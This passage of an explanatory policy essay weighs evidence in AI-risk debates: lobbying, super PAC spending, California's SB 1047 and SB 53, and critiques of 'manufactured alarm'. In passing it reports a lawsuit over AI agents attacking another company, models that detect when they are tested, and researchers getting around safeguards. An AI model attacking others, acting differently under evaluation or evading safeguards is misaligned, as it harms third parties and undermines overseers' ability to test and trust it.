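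The study is more useful for checking a particular organisation. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so a reader who looks only at a company's own comment may miss the most carefully argued version of its position. Advocacy groups can also fill comments with their own reports. Of the 38 commenters who cited their own work most, 13 were civil society organisations and 10 were businesses.

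Written comments are only one way to influence a regulator, and perhaps not the main one. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way the industry exerts influence, 13 named advocacy and ten named influence over academia. These are informed impressions, not measurements, but they suggest that the industry exerts much of its influence before a regulator asks for comments.

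### Election money

Most of the election money goes through super PACs, political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Press reports often confuse donations to these groups with the groups' own spending.

| Amount | What it measures | Whose money | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $180 million | Donations to super PACs and to groups that need not name their donors | AI companies, executives and investors, on both sides | September 2026 |
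| $27.9 million | Spending for or against candidates | Groups opposed to stricter AI rules | 6 November 2026 |
| $44.4 million | Spending for or against candidates | AI safety groups and populist groups critical of the industry | 6 November 2026 |

The first figure comes from the Campaign Legal Center, which wants to end unlimited election spending, and the other two come from Gage. Subtracting the spending from the donations does not show how much is unspent. The donations include both Anthropic's and its opponents', and some of the populist groups get money from teachers' unions, which are not part of the AI industry.

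The spending figures are also approximate. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million by mid-October. That is slightly more than Gage's figure for the whole side three weeks later, so the two must have counted different things.

Spending shows only that someone cares about the result and can afford to try to change it. If heavy spending were a sign of bad faith, the groups that want stricter rules or oppose the industry would look worse than the companies they criticise, because by Gage's figures they outspent the other side by about 60%. A donor who sincerely fears a catastrophe would give money to safety groups, but so might a donor who hopes strict rules will hold back a competitor.

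The advertisements contain little science to check. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior".

The money didn't reliably buy results either. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans AI super PACs backed lost. All ten candidates the populist groups opposed in the general election also lost, but Gage warns against reading much into that because most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

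Spending reveals more when compared with a group's stated aim. Leading the Future says it wants one national law on AI, but according to Hashim and Irwin, it has supported overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard. A group that mainly wanted uniform rules would probably insist that the override and the federal standard pass together. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a belief that Congress would pass a standard later, and a legislator could ask the group about it. The group's record is also mixed, since it spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

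Donations are also easy to attribute to the wrong party. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped fund Leading the Future, which people often call OpenAI's super PAC. But Hashim and Irwin report that he pulled a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. An executive's donations are evidence of what he wants, but only weak evidence of what his company's researchers think about risk.

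Some of the money is hard to trace. Sledge (2026) tracked the groups' spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Bot Mutiny's summary of that analysis, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

### Comparing a company's doubts with its own documents

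A company's publications are better evidence about its doubts than its donations are. Large AI developers publish research papers and safety reports on new models, and they lobby on particular bills. An outsider can compare a company's public claim with what it has written elsewhere on the same subject. The examples in the table are invented.

| What a company tells lawmakers | What it has written elsewhere | Comparison |
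|---|---|---|
| Nobody has shown that our model helps novices make biological weapons. | In its safety report, it wrote that its tests could not rule this out. | Both can be true, but lawmakers have heard only the reassuring half. |
| Experts disagree about whether users can get around safeguards. | Its researchers published a paper explaining how they did it. | The statements conflict. |
| No reliable test for this danger exists. | It relies on such a test when it decides whether to release a model. | The statements conflict, unless it has also admitted that the test is weak. |
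| Nobody knows how likely people are to lose control of AI. | Its researchers have written the same thing. | The statements agree. |

The first row is the closest to real life, since several companies added safeguards in 2025 for this reason. If a lobbyist for one of them mentioned only the lack of proof, he would be leaving out something his employer had considered serious enough to act on.

The comparison is fair only if both statements concern the same claim, and roughly the same model and date. A company may have been unsure in March and found out in June. Reading the whole report also helps, because a sentence about a danger that tests did not rule out may come just before a good reason to think the danger is small.

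Judging a company's lobbying takes the same care. Suppose a company publishes its safety tests voluntarily but opposes a bill that would require it to. That looks inconsistent, but the company might reply that it can correct a bad test within a week, whereas changing a law takes years. This reply is reasonable if the company has proposed a more flexible version of the bill, but much less convincing if it has opposed every version.

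If a company's lobbyists contradict its safety team once, they may simply not have read the team's work. Several contradictions that all make the danger look smaller are harder to explain as carelessness. If honest slips were equally likely to go either way, six slips would all favour the company in only one case in 64 (½^6). Even this pattern would not prove that anyone lied, because people tend to believe what suits them, and a lobbyist who hears mostly from colleagues may sincerely think the danger is exaggerated.

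The most damaging conflicts are between a company's public statements and documents it never meant to publish. ExxonMobil's scientists confirmed the science of climate change while the company's publicity campaigns cast doubt on it, and internal documents exposed a similar conflict at the cigarette companies.

### Where internal evidence comes from

Lawsuits are the strongest source, because a court can order a company to hand over emails and test results. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the July attack by OpenAI's AI agents on another company was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. To argue about foreseeability, both sides will have to address what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand, so the case could produce evidence that outsiders lack. Hashim and Irwin report that eight state attorneys general have also sued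 OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors.

But these are only allegations until a court tests them. The parties may settle before any documents become public, and a judge may keep some of them confidential. Lawsuits are also slow. The cigarette companies planned their campaign in 1953, and according to Abdalla and Abdalla, litigation exposed their motives for funding research about 45 years later, in 1998.

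The prospect of a lawsuit also discourages companies from writing risks down. Casper and colleagues cite the example of *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), which Ford lost after its staff had written risks down.

Whistleblowers and leaks are faster. Leaked documents showed that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. Google has said that its work with universities is not driven by a wish to influence policy, but a former employee in its policy and public relations department disputed this and described personally using a professor for that purpose. However, people who leak documents choose which ones to leak, often at some risk to their careers, so a reader should ask what the other documents contained. One alarming email may also represent only its writer's view.

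Mandatory disclosure is less dramatic and more even-handed, because every company covered by a law has to answer the same questions. It reduces a company's freedom to publish only what flatters it, but the company still writes the report and need not answer questions that lawmakers did not ask.

Public records can show what companies tell governments in private. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, obtained documents on lobbying over the EU's AI Act and concluded that technology companies had used years of pressure to weaken safety obligations. Such documents are good evidence of what a company asked for, but seldom of why it asked.

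Without any of these sources, an outsider can establish that a company's statements conflict, or that it funds one side of a debate. She usually can't establish whether its executives believe what they say, or whether anyone planned to create doubt, so she should accuse the company of inconsistency rather than lying.

She also can't know what a company's unpublished tests have found, whether alarming or reassuring. Hashim and Irwin relate that in October 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a conversation with a friend at Anthropic, who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months and mentioned having inside information. Patel replied publicly that if people at the company really believed this, they should publish the evidence.

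## A worked case: California's AI safety bills

People fought over California's AI safety bills largely in public letters, so an outsider can check most of what they said without a lawsuit or a leak. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024, partly because he wanted better evidence. He signed a weaker bill, SB 53, exactly a year later.

### From the first bill to the second

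State Senator Scott Wiener published an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024. An early version would have created a state body to oversee the development of powerful models, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Bustamante reports in a summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory that the Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May. Wiener amended it substantially in August on advice from industry, dropping a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury. The Assembly then passed it 48–16, and the Senate approved the final text 30–9.

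Experts disagreed about the bill. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig supported it. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership*. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, criticized it.

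When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that Li and other researchers would help the state produce a "science-based trajectory analysis" of the most capable models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li led the expert group with Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. The group took no position on any bill, but it favoured third-party evaluations, whistleblower protections, a system for reporting harmful incidents and published information about safety practices.

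The legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, by 29–8 in the Senate and 45–7 in the Assembly, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

### Measuring the delay and the dilution

The table compares the final text of the first bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), with the law that followed, its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The first bill defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or similarly grave harm such as a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

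| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess before release whether the model could cause critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them | Follow the company's own published framework for assessing catastrophic risk, and publish summaries of the results |
| Release | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
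| Audits | Hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 | None, though the company must describe how it uses third parties |
| Liability | Take reasonable care. The state could sue for damages and, after harm or an imminent threat, for up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model (30% for repeat violations) | Pay up to $1 million per violation |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut down every copy the developer controls | None |
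| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Do not punish employees, or certain contractors and unpaid advisers, for reporting dangers to the state | Do not punish employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting dangers |

Both bills require developers to publish a safety plan, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. SB 1047 would normally have taken effect on 1 January 2025, and SB 53 took effect a year later, so the veto delayed these duties by 12 months. SB 1047's largest penalties would have applied only to harm from 2026 onwards, so the veto weakened them but did not delay them.

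Three of the seven duties in the table disappeared: the ban on releasing dangerous models, the audits and the shutdown requirement. California still has no equivalent of the audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois will require large developers to undergo audits from 2028, two years after California's would have begun.

The other four duties survived, mostly in a weaker form. If a company spent $100 million on computing for a model and a first violation led to harm, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53. If the company spent $1 billion on computing, the maximum penalty would have been 100 times that under SB 53.

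SB 53 also defines a reportable incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 would have required a report if someone stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, the theft itself is reportable only if it results in death or injury.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in a few places. A large developer must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The state can also fine a company that fails to publish a required document, even if nobody is hurt, whereas SB 1047 set no fixed penalty for that.

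### What opponents said about the science

Several opponents made claims about scientific evidence:

- In a letter of 7 August 2024 that the House Science Committee (2024) posted online, Representative Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, wrote that AI safety science was "still in its infancy". She called standards and tests "significantly underdeveloped" and saw "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models.
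- Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote on 19 August, after the amendments, that the field disagreed about its own scope and definitions. They saw a "lack of evidentiary basis" for so restrictive a law.
- Eight trade associations and policy groups wrote in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that the harms were "entirely theoretical". They added that the latest research had found that language models "pose no existential threat to humanity".
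- Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He also thought smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

Eight members of Congress, including Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, repeated the point about scientific evidence in a letter to Newsom on 15 August. Casper and colleagues' quotation exercise uses the words "current evidence suggests otherwise" from that letter. In Lofgren's letter of 7 August, those words are about whether the danger of openly released models justified restricting them, rather than about AI risk in general. She cited a federal report that had advised against restrictions for the time being.

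Much of the opposition had nothing to do with whether the science was settled. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) opens with warnings about innovation, California's economy and American leadership in AI. SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), from two technology trade groups, opens with nearly the same warnings and adds national security, and neither opening disputes the evidence of danger.

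Lofgren also feared that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for what other people did with them, and that companies would leave California. She and Eshoo thought that the bill could entrench the largest companies and that Congress, not a state, should regulate this subject. The NetChoice coalition complained that nobody could work out the "average market prices" of computing on which the bill's threshold depended. It also wanted the state to punish people who misuse AI instead of regulating those who develop it.

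Some of these objections may be right. A legislator who wants to test them needs economists and lawyers, and would learn little by asking whether AI researchers agree about biological weapons. Newsom's main complaint was also about the bill's design. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in a high-risk setting. He accepted that there was a problem to solve, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

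### The seven checks

The grades below apply to the scientific claims only, judged by what people knew in 2024.

| Check | Lofgren | NetChoice coalition | Newsom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expert standing | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| 2. Accurate description | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| 3. Research | Passed | Unknown | Passed |
| 4. Standard of proof | Unknown | Failed | Passed |
| 5. False alternative | Passed | Passed | Passed |
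| 6. Origin | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 7. Conduct | Unknown | Unknown | Passed |

Experts really were divided about catastrophic risk. The expert group, drawing on the first full International AI Safety Report, listed AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control among the risks for which evidence was unclear but growing. Some experts thought such harm was decades away, while others thought it could come within months. They also disagreed about how quickly AI would improve, the subject of the analysis Newsom wanted. The group called methods for testing models "nascent and ad hoc", which is close to Lofgren's description.

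Wiener (2024), *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, cited evidence that the danger was growing. Wiener noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named chemical and biological weapons as a potential threat from their models, and he quoted an expert who had tested one model intensively and found that such tools had become "quite good" within a year. Lofgren should have mentioned this evidence, but none of it contradicted her claim that there was little evidence of actual mass-casualty harm.

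**Accurate description.** Lofgren's description of the field was more accurate than her description of the bill. She called the bill skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks", but it was about weapons, cyberattacks and similar disasters that need not threaten humanity's existence. She also wrote that companies would have to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist. Wiener replied that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already issued a detailed draft. The final bill required developers only to "consider" such guidance.

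Lofgren and Eshoo also overstated one scientific point. In a footnote, they said a statistical analysis had "debunked" a report of emergent capabilities, meaning abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. According to the paper they cited, the suddenness can come from how researchers score a test, which does not mean the abilities are missing. These are real faults, but Lofgren's main claims about the science were fair.

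The coalition presented a single study, by researchers in Bath and Darmstadt, as what the latest research had concluded. The quotation comes from the opening of the University of Bath's press release *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024). Further down, one of the researchers acknowledges that some of the world's top AI researchers share the fear of an existential threat. Another says that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all".

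The study was also about a different danger. It tested whether models acquire complex reasoning abilities without instruction, while SB 1047 was largely about misuse, which the researchers allowed was still possible. The coalition could fairly have quoted their view that regulating on the basis of existential threats would be premature, but the study did not justify calling the question answered. Passing the first check doesn't help the coalition here, because it had not told Newsom that experts were divided.

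Newsom passes the test because he stated his point about smaller models only as a possibility. In a statement the California State Senate published after the veto, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked empirical evidence. But a bill can rest on some evidence even if no one has made the forecast Newsom asked for.

**Research.** Lofgren ran no experiments, but she had helped write a federal law on AI research and supported SB 1047's public computing centre for researchers. Newsom commissioned a study. The coalition's letter cites no research by coalition members on these dangers, but they may have done some.

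**Standard of proof.** Lofgren wanted the legislature to put the bill aside "for further study and consideration". She didn't say what result would satisfy her or when she expected it. Standardized tests would have met one of her objections, and NIST was working on guidance. It is less clear what would have met her objection about mass casualties, if she meant that such casualties had to happen first.

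The coalition did seem to mean that. It argued that the harms were theoretical because nobody had yet used these models to cause a mass-casualty event. A company or a scientist can't supply evidence of such an event before it happens. The coalition was far less demanding about its own predictions, calling the damage to California's innovation economy "all too real" though the bill had not yet become law and its effects were just as hypothetical.

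Newsom said what kind of evidence he wanted and who would gather it. He did not define a "trajectory analysis", but researchers could plausibly produce one.

**False alternative.** None of the three argued that AI must be safe because nobody had proved it dangerous. Even the coalition proposed laws against people who misuse AI, which would make little sense if it thought misuse impossible.

**Origin.** No internal planning documents have come to light for any of them. The coalition stated its economic aims openly in its letter. Lofgren, who represents San Jose, in Silicon Valley, said publicly that she was worried about the region's economy.

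**Conduct.** Lofgren supported the bill's whistleblower protections. After the veto, an advocacy group asked the California members of Congress who had opposed the bill to lead on passing the parts they had said they liked, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*. Whether Lofgren pressed for the parts she supported would be a good test of her sincerity. Their failure to become federal law would not be good evidence against her, because her party was in the minority in the House. A reader would also have to check, group by group, how the coalition's members acted on other safety proposals.

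When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for a study, as someone who wanted evidence would. He chose Li, who had already criticized the bill, to help lead it, so a supporter of the bill might have expected the report to justify the veto. But the group's reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who had backed the bill, and Arvind Narayanan, who doubts many forecasts of catastrophe.

Together, the checks don't support calling the scientific case against SB 1047 a manufactured controversy. Experts had no consensus on catastrophic risk for opponents to misrepresent, and the two politicians described the state of the evidence mostly correctly. The coalition misled Newsom about a study, but its letter alone isn't enough to establish whether it did so on purpose, since someone in a hurry might have read only the first paragraph of the press release.

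### What people have learned since

The evidence changed quickly. In February 2025, OpenAI rated its latest system medium risk for weapons assistance, cyberattacks and autonomous action. By April, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google reported that a model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. The expert group described these results and concluded that evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown between its March draft and its June report.

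The Bath study looks weaker now than it did in 2024. The university said language models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". Within a year, OpenAI's o3 had reached a gold-medal score on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, the top programming contest for high school students. A lobbyist who cited the study today would fail the accurate description check much more clearly than the coalition did in 2024.

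Lofgren's claim about missing evidence is also out of date, at least for cyberattacks, because criminals now use AI to carry them out. Her claim about tests has held up better, since some models can detect when they are being tested.

Events also supported Newsom's point about smaller models. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model that developers could reach a given level of performance with less computing than before. Yet SB 53, the law he signed, uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and puts its heaviest duties on companies with large revenues. The legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models might become dangerous but left them for later laws.

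Newsom cited the threshold as a reason to veto one bill but accepted it in the next. This can reasonably be explained, because a badly placed threshold does less damage when the companies above it mainly have to publish documents, and state officials must now review the definitions every year. But since he accepted the threshold the second time, his concern about small models cannot have been decisive on its own.

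### How the expert group used tobacco and oil

The expert group's report included a history of the tobacco industry, mainly to show what happens when a company knows more about a product's dangers than the government does. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on cigarette packets saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Cigarette companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning, and they opposed a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every packet. The group thought stronger warnings could have changed more smokers' behaviour.

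Secrecy eventually cost the companies money too. In 1998, the four largest settled with the attorneys general of 52 states and territories, and they paid an estimated $200 billion or more over the first 25 years. The group argued that companies are less exposed to such lawsuits if they disclose risks early and let outsiders verify the disclosures.

The group used the oil industry as an example of why forecasts matter. In 1968, researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, warned that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. In 1980 the institute published an optimistic booklet about expanding fossil fuel use, six months after an engineer had told its own task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". The forecasts were useful well before most of the damage occurred, so the group counts modelling and simulation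 as evidence about AI. It also wanted independent experts to check companies' claims.

The group said it was not comparing AI companies' motives with those of tobacco or oil companies. It noted that many AI companies had called for transparency and published safety frameworks, and that only time would show whether they kept their promises. This is a sensible way to use the comparison, because the reason to check a company's claims is that it has information others lack, and that reason holds even if everyone at the company is honest.

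The choice of examples is open to criticism, though. The group also discussed the early internet, where engineers ignored security problems until they were hard to fix, and regulatory successes with pesticides, building codes and seat belts. In every case, rules either came too late or worked. The group gave no comparable example of a false alarm or of a rule that did more harm than good, and the quotation exercise has the same gap.

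### Did a year of study produce a better law?

Defenders of the veto can say that California waited one year and got a law based on better evidence. The legislature cited the expert report in SB 53 and adopted several of its principles. In the Assembly, 13% of those voting opposed SB 53, compared with 25% for SB 1047, though opposition in the Senate barely changed (22% for SB 53 and 23% for SB 1047). Newsom called the new law a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. If other states copy it, a modest law may achieve more than a strict one that only California passes.

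This is a serious argument, and it holds for some of the law's provisions. For instance, a requirement to summarize the results of risk assessments follows naturally from the group's emphasis on gathering evidence. But two facts weaken the argument.

First, California didn't need a year of study for the duties that both sides already accepted. In their letter of 19 August 2024, Lofgren and Eshoo supported the whistleblower protections and called the bill's public reporting requirements "a positive change". Both are central parts of SB 53. Newsom could only sign or veto all of SB 1047, but the legislature could have passed these parts separately in 2024 if its leaders and the governor had agreed on them.

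Second, the study does not explain the largest omission from SB 53, which is third-party evaluations. The expert group called third-party risk assessment "essential", because developers cannot find every danger themselves and have a commercial interest in the result. One of the group's principles lists three key instruments for increasing transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing. The legislature copied that sentence into SB 53 almost word for word, but left out the third-party evaluations.

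That deletion resembles the Dover school board's removal of "yet" from its statement on evolution, but this doesn't prove bad faith. SB 53 does not require anyone to hire outside evaluators, so its drafters may have cut a phrase that no longer matched the bill. They may also have thought that audits would cost too much or that there were too few qualified auditors. Their reason, whatever it was, did not come from the report they were quoting.

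Nobody can say how much harm the year's delay did. Several companies published their risk assessments voluntarily in 2025, and the expert group relied on them. But the legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. It's also impossible to know whether SB 1047 would have driven companies away, as its opponents predicted, or prevented an accident.

### New York, Congress and the European Union

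New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to changes, including cutting the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul argued for consistency, presenting the revised law as building on California's so that the two states would share a benchmark. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report serious incidents, a stricter requirement than California's.

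In 2025, supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws tried to attach one to a federal budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists this failure as part of the background to SB 53. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He and other supporters of a moratorium mainly argued, as the industry's political groups do, that separate state rules would hold the country back, which is not a claim about the science. The expert group's history of tobacco is relevant because it found that weaker federal rules had overridden states' attempts to act more forcefully.

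The European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, 16 and 12 months later than the original ones. When the European Commission proposed the change in November 2025, it said the technical standards companies would need in order to comply were not ready.

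Of the reasons given in these three cases, the Commission's comes closest to a scientific claim, and it resembles Lofgren's complaint about missing standards. But it concerns whether companies have the tools to comply, not whether the systems can do harm. It is also unusually easy to check, because it depends on whether the standards have been published.

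## The same checks applied to those who warn of danger

The California case was mainly about people who opposed a rule, but people who want rules can also misdescribe the science. Some critics think AI companies have manufactured alarm instead of doubt. In their view, fear is good for business, so the companies exaggerate how much scientists agree that a catastrophe is coming.

### The charge that fear serves AI companies

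AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, has made this charge at length. Kayser-Bril, its head of journalism, recalls that "AI risk" used to mean discrimination, deepfakes and similar problems. US and European government documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none paused their own work. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated an extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Moments later, she praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

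Kayser-Bril concludes that the companies used future dangers to make present ones look small, and to suggest that only they could control what they had built. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, AlgorithmWatch's position paper, Müller and Spielkamp explain why a company might prefer to talk about future dangers. These don't threaten its profits, because either AI stays under control and the profits are safe, or it wipes everyone out and profits no longer matter. A finding that a hiring tool discriminates, however, could cost its maker money next year. Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously, but object to how much attention and funding those risks get.

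This gives companies a believable motive, but Kayser-Bril has no internal documents showing that they acted on it. He thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than agreed on it at a secret meeting. They could exploit a real danger in the same way.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) challenged the argument, including the claim that talk of extinction attracts investment. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the most powerful AI, so they are not neutral, but their questions are fair. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT's success explains that growth more simply, and it also explains why more people began to worry. Even if the talk had brought in money, some of it could have paid for work on present harms.

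Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five headlines about AI catastrophes. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the second experiment, readers of those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10, but there was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

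That is good evidence about voters, but Kayser-Bril's complaint is mostly about politicians. A parliament has limited time, so a summit on extinction can push a law on hiring software down the agenda even if the public cares about both. But when the Commission proposed postponing the EU's rules on such software, it blamed unfinished technical standards, not a more urgent danger.

### Regulatory capture

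Regulatory capture means that companies bend rules, or the officials who enforce them, to their own advantage. In AI, the argument is that large companies warn of danger to get rules that smaller rivals and developers of open models cannot follow. Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, reports critics' fears that the push for safety rules will sideline American companies that favour open models. Some also find the timing convenient. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big American companies' warnings come as low-priced open-weight models from China are narrowing their lead.

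Rules can work this way. Suppose every developer must pay $2 million a year for an audit. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, and 20% for a start-up that earns $10 million. Developers of open models also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a law that required them to be able to shut down every copy would prevent them from releasing open models.

It therefore helps to check whom a proposed rule would bind. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies with revenues above $500 million. With that threshold, the start-up would pay nothing for the audit, and companies above it would pay at most 0.4% of their revenue. A large company that wanted to crush small rivals would ask for a different rule, such as a licence that every developer must buy.

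If the big companies were working together to write the rules, they would probably also ask for similar things. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the published proposals of five companies and found large differences.

| Company | Who would check a powerful new model | Power to block its release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new government agency | Yes |
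| OpenAI | An existing federal testing centre | Not addressed |
| Google | A new body that the industry funds and the government supervises | No general power, since developers would certify their own models |
| Microsoft (2023) | A new regulator that licenses models and data centres | Yes, by refusing a licence |
| Meta | The government, which would receive partly trained models | No |

These differences are evidence against a joint plan, but each company may still be seeking its own advantage. Google's industry-funded body might be lenient with the industry. Anthropic's agency could block Anthropic's own models, though a company with a large safety staff would probably pass the agency's tests more cheaply than a rival without one. Meta rejects review before release and argues that the United States could lose its lead if releases were delayed by even a month, a position that also suits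 Meta. Self-interest is consistent with every position in the table, so we cannot use it to tell which company describes the danger correctly.

### Financial trouble as a motive

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and suggested the biggest companies should be allowed to coordinate. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not go public that year, citing safety concerns. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast both companies spend investors' money. They describe the companies' plans for a joint standards body as "cartelization".

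Rivals who agree to slow down can all spend less, so competition authorities would have good reason to examine any such agreement. But the suggestion that companies call for a slowdown to save money is still a guess. One way to test it is to see whether a company's calls for a slowdown fade when it has plenty of cash. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so its statements over the next year or two will be useful evidence.

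This explanation is in tension with the earlier one. If talk of extinction is a way to attract investment, we would expect companies to talk most about racing ahead when they need money. If they call for a slowdown because they are short of money, talk of extinction has not attracted enough investment. Each explanation may be right about some company at some time, but a critic who switches between them can explain anything a company does.

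### People who warn without a commercial stake

Many people who warn about AI do not profit from it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left two months before he was due to receive his shares, and that he said he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. A Pentagon official dismissed the warning. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term.

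Some people who warn of danger also want the opposite of what the companies supposedly gain from fear. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, calls for independent overseers with the authority to prohibit dangerous systems and rejects self-regulation by the industry.

Insiders' private statements are more revealing. The cigarette companies acknowledged the danger in internal documents and denied it in public. Companies that had manufactured alarm would do the reverse, sounding frightened in public while their staff stayed calm. But Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. Samuel Marks, a researcher still at Anthropic, said that employees were generally more worried the more senior they were.

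If they are right, the fear at these companies is mostly sincere. But these are a few people's accounts, and Marks still has a commercial stake. Sincere people can also be wrong, especially if a company attracts staff who already share its fears. Grants can create an interest too, as money from AI products can. Müller and Spielkamp note that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, has directed $336 million to research on keeping AI aligned with human goals. Researchers who depend on such grants have a reason to think the problem is serious.

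### The checks on two claims

The seven checks also work on a claim that the science is settled, with the questions reversed. For the expert standing check, for example, the question becomes whether the relevant experts consider the matter settled. The table grades two claims that campaigners make, stated in their bluntest form.

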